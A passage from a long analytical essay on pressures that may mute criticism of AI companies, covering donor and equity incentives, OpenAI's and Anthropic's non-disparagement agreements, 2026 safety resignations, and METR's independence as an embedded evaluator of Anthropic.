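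Anthropic's employees were about to start donating much more, mostly from spring 2027, so a group deciding in November whether to sign the statement was months away from applying to them for money. The statement was also more provocative than an ordinary critique because its organisers published it on the eve of the listing and accused Anthropic of misleading investors. An employee could see it as an attempt to reduce the value of the shares they planned to give away.

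This makes the fear understandable, but it doesn't show that employees would have punished anyone. People who joined Anthropic because they worried about AI may be more willing than most donors to support its critics. Groups that hope for their grants won't know until these employees have been giving for a few years.

### Hendrycks's own ties

Hendrycks has ties to Anthropic's competitors. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, again for one dollar. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems. His Center's sister organisation sponsored a Californian safety bill, and he gave up his Gray Swan shares in 2024 after the bill's opponents called them a conflict of interest.

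He had little money at stake in either advisory role because the salaries were token, but the social tie remains. A reader may fairly ask why the statement condemns only Anthropic when its preamble says the company's rivals are racing too. The preamble's answer is that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a reasonable ground for accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy but a weaker one for calling it unsafe, because a competitor that never promised to be careful could be more dangerous. Anyone who suspected that the statement helped Anthropic's rivals would not be reassured that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed it.

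The Center's funding isn't clear evidence either way. Open Philanthropy gave it roughly $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and FTX gave it $6.5 million in 2022. American charities don't have to name their donors in public tax filings, so those filings can't show who was funding it in 2026. If the Center still relied on Coefficient Giving, Hendrycks is evidence that a grantee could speak, but if it no longer did, he was freer than most to do so.

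He had also quarrelled with part of the field shortly before. In a September 9 essay, *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The statement ends by accusing Anthropic of seeking power "in the name of the greater good", which sounds like a shorter version of the same complaint. Many people in AI safety entered the field through effective altruism and have some sympathy with utilitarian ethics. Some of them might accept every factual claim in the statement and still refuse to sign what looked like an attack on their morals.

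### Anthropic's answer, and the critics who did speak

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the claim about frightened groups. In September, two months before the statement, it responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by defending its record, saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

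Dario Amodei's October reply to a critic is more relevant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had published a list of nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. Several came up again in the November dispute, including Anthropic's abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change to the safety policy as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better. He also listed sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting a Californian AI safety law and strictly limiting what its models will do in biology. His central argument was that a company has far more influence on others by showing how to build AI responsibly if it is at the frontier,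 so racing to stay there was part of the plan.

Amodei also thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't receive harsh criticism "basically every day". A group deciding whether to sign three weeks later could have found this somewhat reassuring. But it's easy for a chief executive to be gracious to a critic in public, and Amodei can't promise that 5,000 employees will be equally gracious when they choose where to donate.

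Other people broke with the company publicly. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune article of November 28, Nolan (2026) reported that prominent figures in a field long considered Anthropic's ally now regarded it as a threat. One was Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety worker who later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Within effective altruism, *What could be more topical on the EAF* had already complained that Anthropic had never spelled out how it would decide to stop building larger models.

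So people were not generally silent about Anthropic, and some of the criticism challenged its whole strategy. But the examples don't rule out that fear kept some people quiet or anonymous. Adler said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed, but those researchers are unnamed, like the safety groups Hendrycks described. (They may also have meant that Anthropic was ahead, rather than that it was careless.) Nolan's account of strain on the company's safety culture relies on five people she didn't name. Three were former employees, who may have had reasons for anonymity unrelated to grants. The people who attacked the company under their own names were mostly campaigners, academics and people who had already left an AI company.

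A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on, and that it remained true to its vision. The article was general and so was the reply, which didn't address whether Anthropic's critics could expect to raise money from its staff.

### Other reasons not to sign

The wording alone could account for many refusals. The statement combines at least six claims, about the race, the branding, the weakened pledges, the lobbying, the company's safety and its pursuit of power. If a sympathetic researcher had an 85% chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, she would accept all six only 38% of the time. In practice, anyone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the rest, so the true figure would be higher, but anyone who objects to a single phrase must still either endorse it or not sign.

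Some of the statement's wording was easy to object to. It accuses Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, but the company published the revised policy in February and Holden Karnofsky publicly explained it at the time. The charge of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" is ambiguous. Constantin reported that the Center accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, whereas opponents of regulation more often complain that strict safety rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Both camps could agree with the charge while meaning opposite things by it, so a careful policy researcher might not want to sign the statement.

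Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, called Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and wrote that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs. He thought Anthropic might be up to the job if the technical problems were easy enough to solve with operational excellence and sincere concern, but that otherwise the outlook was grim for every company. Someone with these views could agree with Hendrycks at length in private and still not sign the statement because of honest disagreement.

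The list of signatories may have put other groups off. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, signed, and he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Émile Torres, who also signed, is a prominent opponent of effective altruism and longtermism. Hendrycks presented the coalition's breadth as a strength, and for newspaper readers it probably was one. But a safety group trying to persuade Congress to slow AI down would have had to explain why it had joined forces with Verdon.

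Access matters most to evaluators. METR's donation rules mean that it can't have been protecting future gifts from Anthropic's staff, but it could have lost its access to the company by speaking out. It also had a legitimate reason to stay out of any petition, since an evaluator that has publicly condemned a company will find it harder to persuade readers that its next report is impartial. It may also have disagreed with the criticism. In October, as Mowshowitz noted, METR had questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

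Friendship could have had a similar effect even where no grant or contract was at stake. Someone willing to ask a friend hard questions about her employer might still be unwilling to say publicly that she is helping it make a reckless grab for power. For many people in the field, accusing a friend was probably a more immediate worry than money they might receive in 2027.

Some groups may have judged that they could do more good in private. A researcher who talks to Anthropic's safety staff every month might think her arguments there will change more than her name on a public list would. This judgement is hard to tell apart from fear of losing access, because both lead a group to say that signing would reduce its influence. Such a group could show an independent reviewer, in confidence, what it had told Anthropic over the past year. If it had never raised the signatories' objections, fear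 of losing access would be a more likely explanation than a preference for working in private.

Hendrycks is probably right that some groups were afraid, because those hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff had an obvious reason to be. But the list of signers would look much the same if groups had declined to sign because they disagreed with a sweeping text, disliked its sponsors or had friends at the company. He hasn't provided evidence for the word "numerous."

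### What would settle it

The Center could start by publishing, without names, how many groups it approached, how many refused and what reasons they gave. An outside pollster could then survey every invited group anonymously, asking first which of the statement's claims it accepted and then why it hadn't signed. Suppose 30 groups had refused. If 20 of them rejected at least one claim, Hendrycks's account could apply to at most ten. The pollster would have to be someone neither the Center nor Anthropic's donors could pressure, or the groups might again give whichever answer seemed most polite.

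The pollster could also separate the effect of money from that of access by comparing groups that hope for donations but need no access with groups like METR, which refuse gifts from AI companies' staff but need a company's permission to do their work. If the groups hoping for donations agreed with the statement but stayed silent unusually often, fear of losing money would be the better explanation. Silence mainly among groups like METR would suggest that they feared losing access or wanted to look impartial as evaluators.

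A new statement could test the same thing by observing what groups do. Its organiser would have no ties to Anthropic's rivals, would limit the text to one or two checkable claims, and would promise to publish the names only if at least 30 groups signed. Groups that had feared standing alone could then sign at much less risk, while those that thought Hendrycks was wrong would have no new reason to sign.

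## What do jobs, equity and exit agreements do to criticism of AI companies?

Pressure not to criticize AI companies is better documented from employers than from donors. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts let it cancel shares that former employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company, and some who promised have since explained why. No document has surfaced in which a donor threatens a safety group over criticism of an AI company.

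### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. OpenAI's equity consisted of "profit participation units", which holders could sell only in sales the company organised.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that new OpenAI employees signed paperwork saying that if they left, they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so the employees Piper spoke to hadn't given that line much thought. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees also banned them from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives, and from telling anyone about the ban. Some got only seven days to sign it. Even employees who signed might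 not be able to sell their units, because OpenAI could still exclude former employees from the sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign its exit agreement, which he expected to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, did sign, and said once he could that his only reason was to avoid losing his vested equity. Disputes about donors almost never produce such direct evidence that someone gave up the right to criticize an organisation for money.

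The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled everyone else. Suppose 20 researchers leave, ten have serious complaints, and only one of those ten refuses to sign. The public hears one complaint, sees the other 19 leave politely, and can't know that those 19 signed an agreement.

After Piper's first article appeared on May 17, 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual.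 Hilton and others had already signed, though Altman may well be right that OpenAI never carried out the threat.

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asking companies not to use such agreements to suppress concerns about risk. Five of the seven signers who had left OpenAI gave their names, while all four who still worked there were anonymous. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that ending the ban helped former employees more than people who still had a job to lose.

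Somebody could test this properly, because OpenAI lifted the ban for everyone at once. If the ban had been keeping people quiet, those who left OpenAI before May 2024 should have become noticeably more critical in the months after it was lifted. People who left Google DeepMind in the same years faced no similar threat, so they should have changed less, even though they were reading the same news.

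Current employees can also face restrictions on what they publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had quit in protest, and his account would be easier to assess with the papers he thinks the company discouraged.

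### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement clauses, but in severance agreements, which offer departing employees extra money. As far as is publicly known, employees who refused to sign would not have received that money but would have kept the equity they had earned, so the pressure was weaker than at OpenAI, and fewer people faced it.

Oliver Habryka revealed these clauses in July 2024, almost two months after the scandal at OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that the company had recently been removing them because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns, and that people who had signed them were free to say they had. He also expressed the company's regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".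 Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen clearly banned people from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit about this and that he couldn't have misread it.

Habryka was right about the facts, at least for some agreements. Calling McCandlish's description of them a lie also requires that he knew it was wrong, which is harder to show. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the secret agreements were bad and that McCandlish's reply was misleading, though McCandlish had since clarified it. The timing reflects worse on Anthropic than the wording does, because its leaders had seen OpenAI's public scandal over secret clauses and said nothing publicly about their own until somebody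 else did.

### Owning part of the company one judges

Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. If an employee has $2 million in shares and her criticism lowers the company's value by 10%, she loses $200,000. She loses the same amount if she persuades her managers to cancel a profitable model and the company's value falls by as much, so equity can also affect advice that the public never sees.

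Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Under his post, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity when he might have to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Another Anthropic employee, who also held shares, answered that he didn't think they affected his decisions much. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and he couldn't remember ever thinking about their value when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. A third commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word.

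A pledge to charity reduces the owner's personal stake, but it can increase the total amount that depends on the share price. According to the same employee, Anthropic donates three shares for every one that early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee owns shares worth $10 million and pledges half of them. Charities will get $20 million after the match, and she keeps $5 million. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost her $1 million before the pledge. Now it would cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, she has more reason than before to want Anthropic to succeed.

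The employee agreed that the pledged money was a source of bias, but thought his own shares hardly added to it. He expected that his colleagues would probably donate far more than he could to causes he supported, so even without equity he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to do well. He thought most people reading the discussion were probably in a similar position. This is a reasonable defence of his own choice, but if he is right, the wider problem is worse, because the same bias affects researchers who have never owned shares in Anthropic but hope that its staff and co-founders will fund their work.

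He also thought that friends, colleagues and even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's views far more than equity did. That may be true, but a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change their friendships.

Carlsmith took the conflict of interest seriously but decided to accept the equity for now, leaving open the possibility of giving it up later. He gave both selfish and altruistic reasons, including financial security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He also considered whether AI companies should pay everyone in cash, or pay only their safety staff in cash while matching other employees' total pay. Without such a policy, safety staff who refused equity would take a very large pay cut, and he worried that a norm of refusing it would push researchers towards jobs building more powerful models.

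Equal pay in cash looks like the best of these options for people who judge whether a model is safe. It would remove their direct stake in the share price without making safety work worse paid than other work. They would still depend on the company for a salary, and under the 99% argument many would still want it to do well for charity's sake. They could also lose some influence with colleagues because, as a commenter pointed out, an employee with shares can say that a safety measure will hurt her own finances too. Outsiders are harder to convince this way, since many assume that warnings about superintelligence are good for business.

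People can also have a financial stake in an AI company through a spouse's equity. A reader told Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. He replied that she wasn't planning to sell all of her equity, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

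Anthropic seems to want employees who could bear their stock losing its value. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that Anthropic's interviewers were asking job applicants how they would feel if the stock became worthless. One applicant wrote anonymously that the interviewer didn't seem to like it when he admitted he wouldn't be happy. The question may filter out some people who mainly want to get rich. But applicants spend money preparing for these interviews, and they can rehearse an answer once the question is public.

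### The jobs people hope to get

A safety researcher at a nonprofit has no equity to lose, but she may want some, and an American charity has no shares to offer her. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, each 1% of the company that its staff own is worth $15 billion. That averages about $2.8 million for each of its 5,300 employees, roughly what Redwood Research spent on its entire operation in 2024, though holdings differ enormously between early and recent employees.

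Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of getting a company job that would pay her $1.2 million more over four years, and publishing a harsh critique of the company would halve that chance. The critique would cost her $120,000 in expected pay. If a dozen companies offered similar jobs and only one would hold the critique against her, her expected pay would barely change. Offending a company is expensive when only three or four employers pay this well and it is the only one of them she trusts on safety.

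People move from the field's main funder to Anthropic, as Karnofsky and Carlsmith did, but many go elsewhere. Two of Carlsmith's colleagues on Open Philanthropy's research into advanced AI also left in 2025, Lukas Finnveden for Redwood and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. Three departures are too few to show a pattern, and nobody has published complete figures on where the staff of funders and safety nonprofits go next.

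A researcher can criticize one AI company and still be hired by a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. He joined Anthropic the same month. If job prospects affect what people say, safety researchers would probably criticize companies they would never join more bluntly than the one where most of them would like to work.

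Critics' hopes of working at Anthropic may help explain why it has received less public criticism than OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that Anthropic had largely avoided protest resignations until Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, while OpenAI had received most of the public criticism. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had behaved better. Comparing critics who want to work in the industry with equally expert critics who don't, such as tenured professors, would help to separate the two explanations. If the professors saw a much smaller difference between the companies than the other critics did, hopes of a job at Anthropic would be a plausible reason for the rest of the difference.

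### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner's conflict with Sam Altman was over a board seat, not money. In October 2023 she was a director of OpenAI and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on costly signals, which are promises or actions that would be damaging for someone who didn't mean them. One example was Anthropic's decision to delay Claude's release, which showed restraint at a commercial cost. The paper contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to have caused at other companies.

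The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper had hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner later said Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. In November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

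A director who publicly praises a competitor would irritate most chief executives, so Altman's annoyance is understandable. But OpenAI's board was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', and directors with that duty need more freedom to criticize than ordinary ones. The comparison that annoyed Altman was a short, mild passage in a long academic paper, yet if Toner's account is right, it was enough for him to try to remove her. The paper was only one of several disputes between him and the board, so it can't by itself explain why the board fired him in November.

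### Speaking out in 2026

Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Leaving early was a costly signal, to use the term from Toner's paper. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which was unlikely to protect that investment.

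His accusation was mostly about the future. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. The warning was not new, and in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why it had spread so widely when many earlier ones had not.

Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted him as writing that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees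 tended to be more worried. Coxon claimed that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. This is one former employee's impression, but if it is right, these executives understate the danger in public, whereas critics who call the warnings marketing would expect them to exaggerate it.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI followed within a month. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that new rules would not be enough and that AI companies should run themselves more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems to catch human error. He said OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", according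 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

Robinson attacked his employer's whole way of working, and nothing suggests that an exit agreement held him back. But he left after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No reporting connects the dismissals with his resignation or with any criticism the three had made. Still, colleagues who read about the dismissals might reasonably become more careful about what they told outsiders.

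Criticism of AI companies by their own staff was common in 2026. According to Nolan, by July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing with so many others is much safer than speaking alone, and signing didn't require them to condemn their own employers.

Hubinger and Marks were harsh about the state of AI safety but not about Anthropic's decision to keep developing AI. Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, and Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon and Robinson, who did call their employers irresponsible or their culture broken, were leaving their jobs. Employees may feel free to say that AI is dangerous but not that their company's strategy is wrong. Or people who think the strategy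 is wrong may leave, so that those who remain sincerely support it. An anonymous poll of current staff could help distinguish these explanations.

### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that people who put safety first should quit. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gives his own past as an example of motivated reasoning. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he changed his mind only after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody had threatened him or bought his silence. His account suggests that a career can weaken people's criticism by changing what they believe, in which case lifting a gag clause would not help.

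Bengio conceded that researchers have real reasons to stay at the companies, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He asked researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio wants to hire these researchers, so he has an interest in their leaving. LawZero also makes his advice easier to follow, because researchers who can do well-funded technical work elsewhere have less to lose by criticizing their employers.

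A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued for working inside an AI company. He thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm because a leading AI company can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most advanced models and giving governments credible evidence of danger. He also argued that one person's work there could be worth doing even if the company did more harm than good. He supported efforts to restrain AI development worldwide, but he didn't want to rely on them alone. He denied that supporting them meant Anthropic should shut down by itself, partly because some of its competitors would carry on.

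Before joining, he negotiated what he could say. Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his own work there, but he could publish freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would also keep its communications staff informally updated on his plans. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. One reader thought the post read like a full justification for turning the job down.

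Carlsmith acknowledged that social pressure could still restrict him. He also acknowledged that having so many safety researchers at Anthropic might make them less willing to speak out against it, and that he would be adding to this problem. He declined to promise that his views wouldn't move towards his colleagues', because he might learn something there that justified the change.

Few people record their views of an employer in such detail before they start. Readers can compare that record with what he writes about Anthropic after several years there. If his criticism becomes gentler and he doesn't give new evidence that persuaded him, readers have reason to be suspicious. He wrote that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted at Anthropic.

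## Can evaluators judge companies where their friends work?

Carlsmith had to take a job at Anthropic to see its work from the inside, but outside evaluators have begun to get a similar view without becoming employees. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

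Some years ago, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under a non-disclosure agreement, and said the work had not provided meaningful oversight. By 2026 METR was publishing verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports, so it matters much more now whether METR is free to displease the company.

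### METR's money

METR once limited gifts from AI companies' staff to less than half of its funding. That limit offered little protection, because few organisations could lose 40% of their income without layoffs. METR now refuses such gifts altogether, including any that an employee of a frontier AI company directs without being the donor.

The new rule is expensive for METR, which competes for researchers with the companies it studies and had said that fundraising limited its hiring as pay at those companies soared. Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the field's richest donors, and METR has ruled itself out as a recipient before most of them can give. A group seeking their money would be unlikely to adopt such a rule.

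Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, a TED-based funding initiative that provided its first large grant, and foundations such as Packard, Pew and Schmidt Sciences. The UK's AI Security Institute, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street have also given money. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This group is much more varied than Epoch's donors, although we can't tell from a list of names whether one of them supplies most of the money.

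The rule applies to employees, so investors' money can still reach METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another supporter, gets its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. An Anthropic employee could also give to a pooled fund whose managers later chose to support METR. On a plain reading, the rule would allow this, because she neither made nor directed the gift to METR. But she would have little leverage over METR, since she can't threaten to withdraw money she never chose to send there.

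Free tokens are a larger exception. AI companies supply them for METR's evaluations, research and engineering, and several have done so even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. Gyges is right that tokens are worth money, and METR would need to raise more if it had to buy them. A donor could cover that cost, but METR would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

### Friends, job offers and the reasonable outsider

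METR's rule on donations does not cover its staff's friendships with company employees or the research centre where it has worked alongside some of them. For these ties, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy in which staff are to write down the full details of a possible conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

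This is close to the standard for American financial auditors, which is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor could be impartial. METR's staff are badly placed to apply such a standard alone. They know their colleague and have probably seen her argue with her friends at Anthropic, so they may trust her more than a stranger would. METR could show a short description of each conflict to a few people outside AI safety and publish their opinions.

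Rules about money are simpler to apply than rules about friendship. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the evaluator removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A similar rule for friendship would have to define a friend. In a field this small, it could also exclude many of the people who best understand how AI companies work.

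The hardest case so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bak-Coleman points out, linking to METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, covers only whether evaluators simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, and METR truthfully answered "No".

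By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives another example that such a rule would have covered. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI and other companies, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't include his old job.

METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, but to decide how far to discount the assessment, readers would also need to know what the evaluator did. Someone who drafted the conclusions had much more opportunity to bias the assessment than someone who cleaned data. A former employee's bias is even harder to judge, because he might go easy on his old colleagues or hold a grudge against them.

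Bak-Coleman's comparison with cardiology suggests a workable compromise. When two American heart associations write guidelines, a panelist with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. METR could similarly draw on the knowledge of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic but keep her out of the final judgement. METR is well placed to propose this change because its staff contributed to AEF-1, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

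### What the comparison with auditors gets right

Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic altogether if it followed the rules for financial audits. As Gyges describes them, those rules apply to the people doing the work and also to the managers who control their careers, so METR couldn't comply just by picking evaluators with no friends at the company.

METR is stricter than an ordinary auditor about fees, though looser about friendship. A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, and the firm usually hopes to keep the client for years. METR, by contrast, takes no payment from Anthropic.

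Gyges nevertheless traces some of METR's money back towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges also says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects an understanding that the money would go to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. METR names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving in its list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others".

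Even if Gyges is right about the grant, it would take several steps for Anthropic's displeasure to affect METR's budget. Somebody at Anthropic would have to complain to Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving's staff, they would have to care enough to pressure RAND, and RAND would then have to punish METR. Each step is possible, but Coefficient Giving would more easily influence METR through the people who have moved between them. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, and they may have brought its way of thinking with them.

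Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's roughly 35 employees work directly on evaluating models. That is probably too harsh, since METR lists 25 people as technical staff, though not all of them evaluate models. But Gyges is right about the difference in scale, because six people inside a company of 5,300 can't watch everything. They have to choose a few questions, and they depend on employees to mention problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

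METR can't by itself resolve the objection that Anthropic can make it leave, whereas a listed company has to have an auditor. Gyges accuses METR of complicity for not correcting Amodei when he compared it to a bank supervisor. METR's old statement that it wasn't an auditor weakens the charge that it wanted to mislead anyone. But that statement predates its move into Anthropic's offices, and a new one explaining what METR can't do there would help the public.

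Anthropic is also less free to end the arrangement than it looks. In September Amodei publicly promised to embed evaluators, and the company then named METR as one of them. Expelling METR soon after a critical report would be very embarrassing. The threat of reduced cooperation is more credible in small decisions that outsiders wouldn't notice, such as how quickly staff answer a question or whether they volunteer a document.

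### Twelve evaluators in a small world

The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 member organisations. In November 2026 it published an open letter setting out conditions for the work of embedded evaluators, including that companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman replied by mapping the members' connections. He found, for example, that a METR board member and former chief operating officer had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight had previously worked for OpenAI, for a research centre with funding from effective altruists, and for Longview, whose pooled funds support METR.

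He asks how we'd react if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid evaluators called "Cleaner Futures" to assess BP and Shell. Most people would laugh. He expects defenders to answer that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, and he replies that what matters is the structure and the public's trust in it.

People involved in the Forum contacted him and referred him to AEF-1. After reading the standard, he wrote the second article, in which he complains that the 19-page document ignores the large existing literature on conflicts of interest. He notes that the medical journal editors' policy takes about one page. Referring him to the standard was reasonable, because a field with published rules is better than one without, but the rules don't address the overlapping boards and donors he originally complained about.

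The overlap is a practical problem even if everyone on the chart is honest. Companies and governments may want a second opinion on whether a model is safe. If the second evaluator shares advisers, donors and assumptions with the first, its agreement adds less than it seems to, because both could miss the same flaw, just as five reviewers who relied on one engineer could. When one of the Forum's members checks another's work, they could help by disclosing which people and donors they have in common.

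Social ties haven't kept all of these people quiet. Guidelight's Steven Adler, for example, has criticized Anthropic under his own name. He might have held back if he had come from Anthropic rather than OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman's map of who knows whom can't predict that. The map is best read as a list of relationships that evaluators ought to disclose.

An evaluator that is independent of the company it examines can still have a reason to be unfair if it has ties to a rival. His recent example is Goodfire, an AI research company that Anthropic invested in in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. He acknowledges that nothing in the announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the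 stake did have an effect, it would presumably make Goodfire harder on OpenAI.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

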